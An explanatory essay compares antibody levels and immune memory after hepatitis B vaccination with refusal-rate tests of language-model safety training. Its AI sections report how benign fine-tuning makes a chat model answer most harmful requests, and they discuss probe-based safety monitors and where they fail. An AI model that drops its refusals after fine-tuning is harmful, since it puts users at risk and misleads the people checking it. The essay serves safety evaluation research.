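# Does a falling marker mean lost protection? Antibody levels, immune memory and tests of AI safety training after fine-tuning

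## Markers, protection and memory in vaccines and in language models

Doctors usually measure antibodies in the blood to find out whether a vaccine still protects someone. Similarly, AI developers usually test whether a language model's safety training still works by counting how often the model refuses harmful requests. A fall in either number does not necessarily mean that protection has fallen, and immunologists have spent decades working out when a fall in antibodies does.

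Suppose a nurse had the full course of hepatitis B vaccine as a student. Fifteen years later, a blood test finds that the nurse's antibody level is below the accepted threshold for protection against this liver virus, which is 10 milli-international units per millilitre (mIU/mL). By that measure the nurse is unprotected, but one more dose may well raise the level far above the threshold within two weeks, much faster than in a person who was never vaccinated. If so, cells able to make the antibody must have persisted since the original course.

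In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent a standard set of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. A second model classified 6.2% of the answers as unsafe. After the researchers trained the chat model further on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, the figure rose to 75.4%. In models damaged this way, ten examples of refusing harmful requests brought the figure down to zero.

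The apparent similarity between vaccines and language models needs to be tested part by part, starting with the distinction between markers and protection. A marker is a quantity that people measure because they think it indicates protection, such as an antibody level or a refusal rate. Protection is the outcome that matters, meaning no disease after exposure to the virus, or no harmful output when a model in use receives a harmful request.

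### Antibodies and the cells behind them

An antibody is a protein that sticks to one particular shape, usually a patch on the surface of a virus or bacterium. Some antibodies block a virus from entering cells. Others help kill a bacterium, or tag it so that white blood cells swallow it. An antibody's titre is its measured amount or activity in the blood.

Antibodies come from B cells, a kind of white blood cell. After vaccination, the B cells that fit the vaccine protein multiply, and some of them turn into plasma cells, which secrete large quantities of antibody. Most plasma cells soon die, but a minority settle in the bone marrow and keep secreting for years. Other descendants of the same B cells become memory B cells, which secrete no antibody while at rest. If they meet the same protein again, they divide and produce new plasma cells much faster than in the first response. T cells, another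 kind of white blood cell, kill infected cells directly and help B cells multiply. They also leave memory cells.

A blood test for antibody therefore measures what plasma cells have been producing, and does not directly measure memory cells. Jilg (2011), in *Humoral and cellular immune responses after hepatitis B (booster) vaccination*, uses "immune memory" for both the long-lived plasma cells that keep antibody at a protective level and the memory B and T cells that allow a faster response when the pathogen returns. But memory cells can remain after antibody is lost, and Jilg reports memory B and T cells in a group of 15 vaccinated people who had lost their antibody. The term is therefore more useful if it refers only to the memory cells. The rapid rise in antibody that these cells produce on re-exposure is called an anamnestic response, and a challenge dose is a single vaccine dose given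 years later to test for it.

Vaccine developers measure antibody mainly because waiting to see who falls ill can take years. They look for a correlate of protection, an immune marker that statistically predicts who is protected. PATH's *Using artificial intelligence to accelerate vaccine development* gives the example of updated COVID-19 boosters, which arrived sooner because a simple antibody test could replace lengthy trials. A correlate in this wide sense need not provide any of the protection. Plotkin (2010), in *Correlates of Protection Induced by Vaccination*, reserves "correlate" for a response that is responsible for protection, and calls a marker that merely stands in for that response a "surrogate".

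### Weights, activations, refusal rates and probes

A language model is a large calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They determine how the calculation runs, and they stay the same between conversations unless someone trains the model again. Its activations are the intermediate results, which the model computes anew for each prompt, at every layer and for every token.

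The comparison is already loose here. In the body, some cells produce antibodies and others hold immune memory, so one kind can be lost while the other remains. No one can point in advance to a similar division in a model, where current behaviour and behaviour that could easily be restored depend on the same set of weights.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) expect a safety-aligned model to comply with ordinary requests as well as refuse harmful ones. Developers train the model by showing it suitable answers or by steering it towards answers that people prefer. The data can be as simple as a question about making a bomb paired with a one-line apology and refusal, an example from *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026).

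Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, such as medical questions or program code, and it is benign when the data contain nothing harmful. In its usual form it adjusts the weights so as to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a prompt, y for the desired answer, and π_θ(y | x) for the probability the model assigns to that answer. E is an average over the new data only. The formula has no term for preserving the earlier refusals, so training will make a change in the weights that improves the medical answers even if it also weakens refusal.

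The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Many papers report roughly the opposite, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests that get an answer a judge marks unsafe. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can respond to a harmful request with something harmless. Some papers instead count every answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack. A higher refusal rate is not always better. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, average the refusal rate over seven benchmarks and warn that the result is "not a complete safety measure", since a model that refused everything would score perfectly. They report separately how often a model refuses harmless prompts that sound alarming.

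A probe looks inside the model instead. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property such as harmfulness from the activations. The basic form in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) amounts to

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations at some token, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a way of finding out what information a network's activations carry, and researchers later turned them into safety monitors. The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so that 0.5 is chance. A good AUROC does not say where the cut-off should lie. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold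 set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

The refusal rate is a more direct marker of protection than the probe score. To measure it, a tester sends the model harmful requests and checks its responses. Doctors may not do the equivalent by exposing vaccinated people to hepatitis B virus. A refusal test is thus closer to a small exposure trial than to a blood test, and the probe score is more like an antibody titre. The refusal rate is still only a marker, because test requests are not the requests that people send in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy", in which benchmark designers first reduce the idea of safety to a set of prompts and then reduce the model's outputs to a score. In its survey, 68% of benchmarks relied on isolated single-turn exchanges.

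### Four combinations of marker and protection

The marker and protection can each hold or fall, which gives four cases. The vaccine examples in the table come from Plotkin. The model examples draw on experiments by Guo and colleagues, except for the probe below its cut-off, which is hypothetical.

| Marker | Protection | Vaccines | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Held | Children in rural Senegal with measles antibody above 125 mIU/mL were highly protected when exposed. | After a lighter form of fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, a model gives unsafe answers to 2.4% of test requests, and presumably to few in use. |
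| Fallen | Held | Hepatitis B antibody is below 10 mIU/mL, but memory cells respond before disease develops. | A probe's scores slip below its old cut-off on a new kind of prompt, while the model goes on refusing. |
| Held | Lost, or never there | A child has antibody that binds to meningococcal bacteria but does not kill them. | A refusal signal is still readable inside the model, which answers the harmful request anyway. |
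| Fallen | Lost | Antibody against the bacterium Hib is gone at the time of exposure, and the memory response is insufficient. | The model answers most harmful test requests, and a user who sends one gets an answer too. |

The meningococcal case arises because laboratories can test for antibody in more than one way. Young children who receive the older type of vaccine, made only from the bacterium's sugar coat, develop antibody that shows up in a binding test. Plotkin reports that this antibody does not kill the bacteria in a second test, and that only the killing test tracks protection. These children were never protected, so this is not strictly a case of lost protection.

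In a matching case for language models, Guo and colleagues decoded the activations at each layer as though that layer were the last. After benign fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and higher. Someone who tracked only the refusal score would have missed the change in behaviour.

The nurse belongs in the second row if immune memory still provides protection. A convincing entry for the refusal rate is harder to find. A model that complies with harmful test requests will most likely comply with similar ones from users, unless something outside the model, such as a filter, stops the answer. One exception is a model that now gives safe, useful replies instead of flat refusals. A simple count of its refusals would drop with no loss of protection, but a judge that checks the answers for harm should detect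 the difference.

### Three questions inside "has it decayed?"

People who ask whether a vaccine's effect has worn off, or whether safety training has, may be asking any of three things.

They may want to know whether the marker has fallen. This is the easy question, as long as both measurements use the same method (the same laboratory test, or the same requests and judge). The marker has fallen for both the nurse and the fine-tuned Llama model.

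They may want to know whether the underlying capacity remains. For the nurse, a challenge dose can show this. For a model, the rough equivalents are to retrain it briefly on refusals and see how fast they return, or to look for traces of the capacity in its activations. Each test should also be run on a control, either a person who never had the vaccine or a model that never had safety training. Without one, brief retraining might be restoring an old ability or quickly teaching a new one. AI researchers disagree about whether the capacity remains. Alssum and colleagues treat the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task interferes with what the model learned for an old one. Guo and colleagues think that the relevant knowledge largely survives, and that fine-tuning disrupts the late steps that turn it into a refusal. People who say that a model has "forgotten" its safety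 training are taking a side in this dispute, often without meaning to.

Some markers track only the capacity to respond. Gavi's *Could a blood test tell you how well a vaccine will work* describes "sentinel antibodies", which do nothing against the virus that causes COVID-19 but appear to signal how vigorously a person makes antibodies in general. A high reading would suggest a strong response to the next vaccine dose, but it would not show that the person is protected today.

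Or they may want to know whether the surviving capacity would act in time. Hepatitis B develops slowly enough that memory cells may be able to respond first, whereas protection against Hib requires antibody to be present already. In both infections the pathogen triggers the memory response, but an ordinary chat model has no comparable process. A harmful request changes the model's activations but not its weights, so the ten examples that restore refusal help only if somebody has already noticed the problem and retrained the model. Even solid evidence that the capacity survives would therefore not settle whether the model is protected, and the analogy seems weakest here.

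### Borrowed vaccine words

AI safety papers use a lot of vaccine vocabulary, but mostly to name defences rather than to work out the comparison with immunity. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) searches during safety training for the small disturbance to the model's internal representations that would most damage its safe answers, and trains the model to give those answers despite it. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) varies the disturbance from layer to layer. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a step of training on harmful data and penalises the model according to how much it would learn from that step. It takes its name from Vaccine but describes its design idea as "completely different". Unlike a medical booster, which comes years after the first dose, it is applied before fine-tuning. The Antibody method of Nguyen and colleagues makes the model slow to learn from harmful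 examples and then gives such examples less weight during fine-tuning.

In these papers, the threat is later training on harmful data, so fine-tuning corresponds to the pathogen. In the comparison with the nurse, benign fine-tuning corresponds to the passing years, and the harmful request to the pathogen. Even if a defence called Vaccine worked perfectly, that would not show whether a model retains the capacity to refuse after its refusal rate has fallen.

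Some papers borrow more from biology. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets out formal conditions for calling a model immunized, including that it resists harmful training and that this resistance extends to harms outside the data used to build the defence. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* still used the term in late 2026. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training models on small doses of labelled falsehoods to protect them against misinformation. In *AgentAntibody* (2026), "immune memory" is a stored library of defences for AI agents, kept up to date by users' feedback. In *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026), Shen, Chang and colleagues match memory B and T cells to a layer of software through which agents would share defences. Their paper proposes a design and does not examine whether safety training leaves anything like immune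 memory behind.

Five searches of the preprint literature and one of the wider web, in early December 2026, found no published work that tests whether the distinction between antibody levels and immune memory applies to safety training. A search of that size can easily miss something. The closest work found was *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), which takes statistical methods used in clinical trials to decide when a convenient measurement can replace the outcome itself, and applies them to changes in products built on language models. Schultzberg examines whether, across many past changes, a gain on an offline test predicts a gain with real users. In data on 183 changes from the media site Upworthy, the relationship was weak, and under Schultzberg's decision rule all of them needed a live trial.

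## How an antibody level is shown to predict protection

The nurse's blood test is informative only if studies have shown that an antibody level of 10 mIU/mL is associated with protection against hepatitis B. Researchers can fairly easily show that people with more antibody fall ill less often, but it is harder to show that a vaccine prevents disease because, or to the extent that, it raises antibody. Even that result may not apply to people unlike those in the original trial, or to the same people fifteen years later.

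### From predicting risk to predicting protection

Qin, Gilbert and colleagues (2007), in *A framework for assessing immunological correlates of protection in vaccine trials*, noted that researchers had used "correlate of protection" for at least three different ideas, and named each one. A correlate of risk is an immune marker that predicts who gets the disease. A level 1 surrogate of protection also predicts how well the vaccine works, at least in the setting where the trial took place. A level 2 surrogate of protection also predicts this in new settings, such as with another vaccine formulation, population or a changed virus.

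"How well the vaccine works" has a standard measure, vaccine efficacy:

VE = 1 − (risk of disease with the vaccine) / (risk of disease without it)

The higher levels need much more data. According to Gilbert's course slides, *Introduction to Frameworks for Assessing Immune Correlates of Protection* (2017), a single efficacy trial can reveal a correlate of risk, and a large one may be enough for a level 1 surrogate, but a level 2 surrogate takes several trials under varied conditions. Gilbert renames the level 1 surrogate a "specific" correlate of protection and the level 2 surrogate a "general" one. *Dealing with positivity violations in mediation analysis via weighted controlled effects* (2026) uses the term in roughly the same way, defining a correlate of protection as a correlate of risk that reliably predicts vaccine efficacy.

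A marker can predict risk very well without measuring a vaccine's effect. *Good CoP, bad CoP?* gives the example of people who carry two copies of a gene variant called CCR5Δ32, which may protect them against HIV better than any vaccine could. The variant is a correlate of risk but cannot be a correlate of protection, because vaccination does not change a person's genes. An antibody level could be similarly misleading if it mainly reflected how strong a person's immune system already was, or how often they had been exposed to the pathogen.

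A correlate of protection is mechanistic if it helps cause the protection, and non-mechanistic if it predicts protection only because it tends to rise and fall with whatever does cause it. Plotkin called similar categories "correlate" and "surrogate" in 2010, but had adopted the newer terms by the 2016 talk *Correlates of enteric vaccine induced protection*.

The standard example is the meningococcal vaccine. The mechanistic correlate is antibody that kills the bacteria. To test for it, laboratories dilute a person's serum and add complement, a set of blood proteins that antibody recruits to destroy bacteria. Doctors usually consider the person protected if the serum still kills at a dilution of 1 in 4, or 1 in 8 by a stricter standard. Antibody that merely binds to the bacteria is a non-mechanistic correlate, so it predicts protection only in groups where its level tracks that of the killing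 antibody. Plotkin reports that in adults the killing threshold corresponds to about 2 micrograms of binding antibody per millilitre. The simpler binding test is therefore a reasonable stand-in for adults, but not for young children who received the older sugar-coat vaccine.

This is why Gilbert puts so much weight on mechanism when applying a result to a new setting. One trial provides little direct information about other settings, but if researchers know why the marker correlates with protection, they have some basis for expecting the relationship to hold elsewhere. Much of that knowledge comes from outside vaccine trials, for example from experiments that transfer antibody into macaques and then expose the animals to the pathogen.

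### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a way to decide whether a marker can replace the disease itself as the endpoint of a trial. A marker is a valid replacement if a test of whether the vaccine changes the marker is also a valid test of whether the vaccine changes the risk of disease.

To check this, researchers look for three things in the data. Vaccination must change the marker. The marker must go with the risk of disease among both vaccinated and unvaccinated people. And once the marker is known, vaccination must tell nothing more about disease. In symbols, with Y for disease, S for the marker and Z for vaccination:

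P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

If the condition holds, a vaccinated and an unvaccinated person with the same antibody level face the same risk of disease. The antibody level then reflects all of the vaccine's effect against the disease.

The invented trial below has 1,000 vaccinated and 1,000 unvaccinated people. Its two versions have the same antibody readings and differ only in the number of cases.

| Group | Antibody | People | Cases, marker passes | Cases, marker fails |
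|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | High | 800 | 8 (1%) | 8 (1%) |
| Vaccinated | Low | 200 | 20 (10%) | 4 (2%) |
| Unvaccinated | High | 100 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| Unvaccinated | Low | 900 | 90 (10%) | 90 (10%) |

When the marker passes the test, the risk is 1% for people with high antibody levels and 10% for people with low levels, whether or not they were vaccinated. The vaccine therefore works entirely by raising people's antibody levels from low to high. There are 28 cases among the vaccinated and 91 among the unvaccinated, so its efficacy is 69%.

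Where it fails, antibody is still a correlate of risk, because it predicts risk within each group. But among people with low antibody, the risk is 2% with the vaccine and 10% without, so the vaccine also protects in some way that the antibody test does not measure. There are now 12 cases among the vaccinated, rather than the 28 expected from antibody alone, and the efficacy is 87%. Antibody accounts for 63 of the 79 cases that the vaccine prevents, or about 80%.

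The nurse would be one of the 200 vaccinated people with low antibody levels. If immune memory protects these people, hepatitis B looks like the case in which antibody level fails to predict protection, and a low reading makes the danger seem greater than it is.

Researchers found a similar pattern in rural Senegal when they measured children's antibody levels soon after exposure to measles. Below 40 mIU/mL, vaccinated and unvaccinated children were both highly susceptible. Between 40 and 125 mIU/mL, unvaccinated children were still at high risk, while vaccinated children were usually protected. One interpretation, Plotkin writes, is that the vaccinated children also had cellular immunity, whereas the unvaccinated children had only a trace of antibody from their mothers.

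### How real markers have done

Some markers come close to passing. In a 1943 field trial of an influenza vaccine, 75 of 888 people in the placebo group went to hospital with one strain, compared with 20 of 888 in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 73%. Vaccination raised antibody to that strain. People with higher antibody levels were less likely to go to hospital, and the relationship was consistent between the two groups. Qin and colleagues concluded that the data supported the antibody as a level 1 surrogate.

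The usual way to check is to fit a regression to the trial data:

log-odds of disease = b₀ + b₁Z + b₂S + b₃(Z × S)

The marker passes if b₂ differs from zero while b₁ and b₃ do not. A non-zero b₁ means that vaccination still matters at a given antibody level, and a non-zero b₃ means that antibody level predicts disease differently in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Failing to detect a non-zero b₁ does not show that it is zero, particularly in a small trial. Researchers could fit the same equation to a collection of language models, with fine-tuning in place of vaccination.

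Results for the same vaccine can differ by virus type. The dengue vaccine CYD-TDV targets four types of the virus, and *Microneutralization assay titer correlates analysis in two phase 3 trials* tested an antibody for each. For type 1, the curves relating antibody level to disease overlapped for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, much as Prentice's condition requires. For type 3, people with more antibody had less disease in both groups, but vaccination still predicted disease after the analysis accounted for antibody level. For types 2 and 4, the relationship between antibody level and disease differed between the groups.

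Other markers account for only a small part of a vaccine's protection. For rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea in infants, Gilbert lists no known mechanistic correlate, so researchers measure an antibody called IgA instead. In Bangladesh the vaccine raised IgA, and infants with more IgA had less rotavirus diarrhoea. Yet *Rotavirus-Specific Immunoglobulin A Responses Are Impaired and Serve as a Suboptimal Correlate* estimates that the concentration of IgA explained only 13.2% of the vaccine's effect, and the presence of IgA only 7.8%. The correlation between IgA and illness would not, on its own, have shown that most of the protection came from something else.

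In the rotavirus case, there was protection that the marker did not reflect. Comparing vaccines by a marker can also favor the less effective one. Gilbert describes a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines with about 10,000 participants. The vaccine that produced more antibody against two proteins of the bacterium had an efficacy of 58%, while the one that produced less had an efficacy of 85%. The likely reason is that the vaccines also provoked responses to other bacterial proteins, which those antibody tests did not measure.

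### Where the test itself can mislead

Prentice's third condition compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people who have the same antibody level. A randomised trial assigns the vaccine at random, but who responds to it is not random. Gilbert illustrates the problem with 2,000 vaccinated people, half with strong immune systems and half with weak ones. If 90% of the strong half and 10% of the weak half produce antibody, the vaccinated people without antibody are 900 with weak immune systems and 100 with strong ones. Nobody in the placebo group has antibody, and that group is still half weak and half strong. Comparing the people without antibody therefore means comparing a vaccinated group that is 90% weak with a placebo group that is 50% weak, so the vaccinated group may do worse for reasons unrelated to the vaccine.

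Researchers therefore try to compare people who were alike before the trial in everything that could affect both antibody levels and the risk of disease. They can adjust only for what they measured, so some doubt remains.

For some vaccines the comparison is impossible because people who have met neither the pathogen nor the vaccine have no specific antibody, so there are no unvaccinated people with high levels to compare. Gilbert gives HIV as an example, and the same problem would arise with hepatitis B in people never exposed to the virus. A newer approach avoids this problem by estimating what the risk would be if every vaccinated person had a given antibody level, and comparing that with the risk in the whole placebo group. It still needs good information on why some people respond better than others.

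Even fully meeting Prentice's condition shows only how a marker performs across a group. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) constructs a case where the condition holds across the population but the marker still misleads about individuals. A doctor therefore can't rely on the condition alone when judging one patient's protection from a blood result.

### What a threshold means

Doctors want a threshold antibody level and rarely work with a curve that relates antibody to risk. *A threshold method for immunological correlates of protection* describes how health agencies use a threshold to classify people as protected or susceptible. With a threshold, a company can also test a proven vaccine in a new age group by measuring antibody alone.

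*Correlates of vaccine-induced immunity* (Plotkin, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of threshold. With an absolute correlate, a specific level is very closely associated with protection. With a relative correlate, most infections are prevented at a certain level, but some still occur above it. Tetanus and diphtheria are about as near to absolute as vaccines get, but even there, treating the level as a sharp threshold is partly a convenience. A modest antitoxin level gives considerable protection, one ten times higher gives virtually complete protection, and a few people fall ill despite having plenty of antibody.

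The threshold also depends on what it is meant to protect against. For measles, about 120 mIU/mL is enough to prevent disease, but preventing infection takes about 1,000 mIU/mL. For the bacterium Hib, 0.15 micrograms per millilitre probably keeps the bacteria out of the blood, while keeping them out of the nose and throat is associated with more than 5 micrograms per millilitre after vaccination.

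The protective level also depends on the population. Estimates for pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, mostly lie between 0.18 and 0.35 micrograms per millilitre, but an analysis of an African trial found 2.3. Plotkin suggests that the level was higher there because the doses were closer together or the children were exposed to more bacteria. The type of vaccine can also matter. *Immune correlates of protection for SARS-CoV-2, Ebola and Nipah virus infection* notes that an injected, inactivated influenza vaccine and a live one sprayed into the nose may not share a correlate.

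The most important thing for the nurse to consider is when the blood was taken. Antibody falls after vaccination, so the protective level has to be higher soon after the last dose to allow for the later decline. The trial of the Lyme disease vaccine, which is no longer sold, gave two protective levels for the same antibody, 1,100 units per millilitre just after immunisation and 400 at the time of the tick bite. Applying the 1,100 figure to blood taken in tick season would have classed many protected people as unprotected. Similarly, a person who reaches 1 microgram of Hib antibody per millilitre after the older vaccine will probably stay above 0.15 for some time.

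### Where 10 mIU/mL comes from

The hepatitis B threshold comes from trials of the first vaccines around 1980. In those trials, the vaccinated people who became infected were mostly those who had produced little or no antibody after the full series of doses. Regulators and vaccine specialists settled on 10 mIU/mL as the minimum level that counts as a response to the vaccine.

Doctors are meant to measure the antibody level one to three months after the last dose of a full series. A level of 10 mIU/mL or more at that point shows that priming has succeeded, meaning that the immune system has responded to the vaccine protein by making antibody and, in most healthy people, forming memory cells. The threshold was not designed for determining who is still protected fifteen years later.

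In Prentice's terms, the evidence for the hepatitis B threshold is also weaker than its familiarity suggests. Gilbert's slides rank licensed vaccines by how well researchers understand their correlates, and hepatitis B is in the middle group, below tetanus, diphtheria and the modern Hib vaccine. The threshold is good at identifying people who never responded to the vaccine. It is much less clear how well it predicts protection in people who responded and then lost antibody, and the long-term data suggest that it predicts this rather poorly. Plotkin's 2016 talk cites Chinese children in whom the vaccine was still 89% effective at 15 years despite the loss of antibody.

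A low reading in the nurse may therefore mean that the antibody has faded since the original course, or that the nurse never responded to it. If a test shortly after the course found more than 10 mIU/mL, the nurse did respond. If nobody tested then, the late blood test cannot show which explanation is right, though a challenge dose can help.

### The American vote on testing between doses

In December 2025 the threshold became the subject of a US policy dispute, this time over readings taken too early instead of too late. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccine policy to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had replaced all 17 ACIP members that June. On 5 December the new committee voted 6 to 4, with one abstention, in favour of using antibody tests to decide whether a child needs further doses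 of hepatitis B vaccine.

The usual series has three doses. According to AMGA's *CHC FAQ on December ACIP Meeting*, parents and clinicians would consider a blood test before the second dose, the third or both under the recommendation, and parents could still choose the remaining doses. Healthbeat's *Vaccine panel drops recommendation that all newborns get hepatitis B shot* (2025) reports that the committee wanted insurers to pay for the tests.

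Supporters of testing argued that a child who already has enough antibody may not need another injection. They proposed 10 mIU/mL as the sign of adequate protection, and some members suggested skipping the third dose if the level looked high after the second. In the wider debate about the vaccine that day, the physician Kirk Milhoan asked, "Do I need to give this injection that has some risk?" Other members stressed parents' right to decide. CIDRAP's *CDC advisers drop decades-old universal hepatitis B birth dose recommendation* describes the discussion of testing as very brief.

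The main objection was that no known antibody level after one dose guarantees lasting protection. Adam Langer, the CDC official responsible for hepatitis prevention, told the committee that the trials had tested a three-dose course, so nobody had measured the efficacy of stopping at one or two. Bloomberg Government's *CDC Panel Ends Call for All Newborns to Get Hepatitis B Vaccine* quotes him as saying "we have no data at all" on using blood tests for this decision. KFF Health News' *Vaccine Panel's Hepatitis B Vote Signals Further Turbulence for Immunization Policy* reports liver specialist Brian McMahon's estimate that perhaps 20% to 30% of infants have an adequate level after the first dose. Most children would therefore still need the second dose, and an extra appointment for a blood test gives families one more chance to drop out of the series.

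Langer's objection seems right, and it is compatible with trusting the threshold in people who have finished the series. CIDRAP goes further and writes that there is a lack of evidence linking 10 mIU/mL to protection. That is fair for a child partway through the series but too sweeping for people who have finished it. An infant who reaches 10 mIU/mL after one dose has the same reading as an adult in the early trials but a different vaccination history, and the later doses may affect how long protection lasts as well as how high the antibody level climbs. To justify stopping early, researchers would need to follow children who stopped at that level and see how many became infected.

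The recommendation on antibody testing has had little practical effect. On 16 December 2025, the CDC adopted the committee's separate vote on the birth dose, which left the decision to parents and clinicians when the mother tests negative. On antibody testing, HHS's *Fact Sheet* of the same day said only that the agency would continue to review the evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026) nevertheless lists the testing vote among the changes to federal recommendations.

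A federal court suspended the vote on using a blood test to cut the vaccine series short on 16 March 2026, whatever the vote's status was by then. Judge Brian Murphy's order covered every vote the committee had taken after 11 June 2025, along with the appointments of 13 members. The government appealed only the part about the appointments, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, and the committee had not met again by the appeal hearing on 6 October. In August President Trump signed an order that would recommend hepatitis B vaccine only for certain high-risk groups or after discussion with a clinician, the American Hospital Association reported. That order concerns which children get the vaccine. The vote on the blood test was still suspended in early December 2026.

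## Hepatitis B: testing memory after antibody has fallen

The nurse's blood test, taken fifteen years after the vaccine, gives a fair idea of how many plasma cells are still secreting antibody, but only indirect information about memory cells. To find out whether memory cells remain, researchers give one more dose of vaccine and measure how fast antibody returns. They also look for infections among people vaccinated long ago, which takes much longer but tests protection more directly.

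### Why antibody falls while memory stays

The antibody level depends on how fast plasma cells secrete antibody and how fast the body clears it:

dA/dt = sP(t) − δA

Here A is the amount of antibody in the blood, P(t) is the number of plasma cells at time t, s is the amount of antibody each cell secretes per day, and δ is the fraction of the antibody that the body removes per day. Memory B cells don't affect the equation until re-exposure, when they produce new plasma cells and P(t) rises sharply.

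The main class of antibody in the blood has a half-life of about three weeks, so if all of a person's plasma cells died today, a level of 1,000 mIU/mL would fall to 10 in about five months. Anyone with measurable antibody after fifteen years must therefore still have plasma cells making it. Because antibody clears in weeks while long-lived plasma cells disappear over years, the level at any late date is close to sP(t)/δ, and a slow fall in antibody mostly reflects a slow loss of plasma cells.

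The loss has a fast phase and a slow one, because only a minority of plasma cells are long-lived. A simple way to write this is

P(t) = P₁e^(−at) + P₂e^(−bt)

where P₁ is the large short-lived group, P₂ is the small long-lived group, and a is much bigger than b. After a year or so the first term has almost vanished and the curve flattens. Van Damme, Moiseeva and colleagues (2010), in *Five years follow-up following two or three doses of a hepatitis B vaccine*, saw this shape in adolescents, whose average level dropped rapidly in the first year and more gradually over the next four.

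Suppose the nurse's level was 1,000 mIU/mL once the fast phase was over, and is 10 now. That is a hundredfold fall, and the number of halvings it takes is

log₂(1,000 / 10) = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6

A fall of 6.6 half-lives in fifteen years means a half-life of about 2.3 years. With the same half-life, a colleague who started at 100 would have reached the threshold after seven and a half years, and one who started at 10,000 would take more than twenty-two. When someone crosses the threshold depends heavily on their starting level, and all three people could have equally good memory cells.

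Long-term data from Alaska show how much later antibody levels depend on the starting level. In 1981 health workers there vaccinated more than 1,500 Alaska Native children and adults, who then had among the highest rates of hepatitis B in the world. Bruce's *Protection and Antibody Levels 35 Years after Primary Series with Hepatitis B Vaccine* reports on those who had responded to the original course. After 35 years, 48 of the 69 people whose first reading was above 1,000 mIU/mL were still at or above 10 mIU/mL, compared with only five of the 43 who had started lower.

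Antibody and memory are partly linked, though, since both come from the same original response. In *Characteristics of immune memory 10–15 years after primary hepatitis B vaccination*, Brunskole Hummel, Zitzmann and colleagues (2016) gave a further dose to 23 German adolescents whose antibody had fallen below 10. Everyone who started between 5 and 10 reached at least 100 within four weeks. Of the nine who started below 1, six responded very poorly. Two people below the threshold may therefore have different prospects, so a laboratory report is more useful if it gives the actual figure instead of only "below 10".

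### The challenge-dose test

Van Damme, Dionne and colleagues (2019), in *Persistence of HBsAg-specific antibodies and immune memory*, gave a typical challenge test to 103 adults in Belgium and Canada. They first checked vaccination cards and registries to make sure each person had received three or four doses 20 to 30 years earlier and no booster since. They then took blood samples to measure starting antibody levels and look for signs of past infection. Each person received one injection of the same vaccine and gave blood again 7 and 30 days later.

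The threshold for an anamnestic response depends on the starting level. People who began with detectable antibody, which in this laboratory meant 6.2 mIU/mL or more, had to show at least a fourfold rise, while those with none detectable had to reach 10 mIU/mL. If the nurse started at 8, the level would need to reach 32, but from 3 it would need to reach only 10.

The early sample is needed because a person who has never had the vaccine can also make antibody after one dose. That first response starts from the few B cells that fit the vaccine protein, so it takes longer and usually stays lower. Memory cells are more numerous and quicker to divide. Brunskole Hummel and colleagues took blood on days 3, 7, 14 and 28. In 22 of their 23 adolescents, antibody began to rise steeply between day 3 and day 7, peaked around day 14, and changed little after that.

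Of the 23 people, 11 had reached 10 mIU/mL by day 7, 17 by day 14 and 19 by day 28, so a single test at day 7 would have wrongly suggested that several had lost their immune memory. Three of the four who never reached 10 mIU/mL also had an antibody curve of the usual shape, but lower. The researchers suggest that the curve's shape reflects whether memory cells responded and its height reflects how many there are. They leave open whether such a small response would protect anyone.

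Sampling late can overstate memory, because by four weeks some people with no memory left will have produced antibody from scratch. Jilg lists a group of 127 Chinese people vaccinated at birth and tested again 18 to 23 years later. At 10 to 14 days, 26 of them had reached 10 mIU/mL, and by day 28, 96 had. Depending on the sampling day, the same group could therefore be reported as having mostly lost its memory or mostly kept it. Some of the 70 late responders probably had weak memory and others probably had none, and the antibody level alone can't distinguish them.

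A control group of never-vaccinated people, given one dose on the same schedule, would help a great deal. The 2019 adult study did not have one. A rough correction is possible if we know how often a first dose produces 10 mIU/mL. With r for the observed response rate, m for the share of people with memory and f for the share of people without memory who respond anyway,

r = m + (1 − m)f

In Alaska, 74% of people with low antibody responded to a dose given after 35 years. The only figure at hand for f comes from the American debate on testing between doses, in which the liver specialist Brian McMahon estimated that 20% to 30% of infants have an adequate level after their first dose. If 25% also held for the Alaskans, m would be about 65%. Infants are a poor proxy for middle-aged adults, so the exact number is unreliable. The correction is large enough to matter, but too small to account for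 most of the responses.

### Results after ten to thirty-five years

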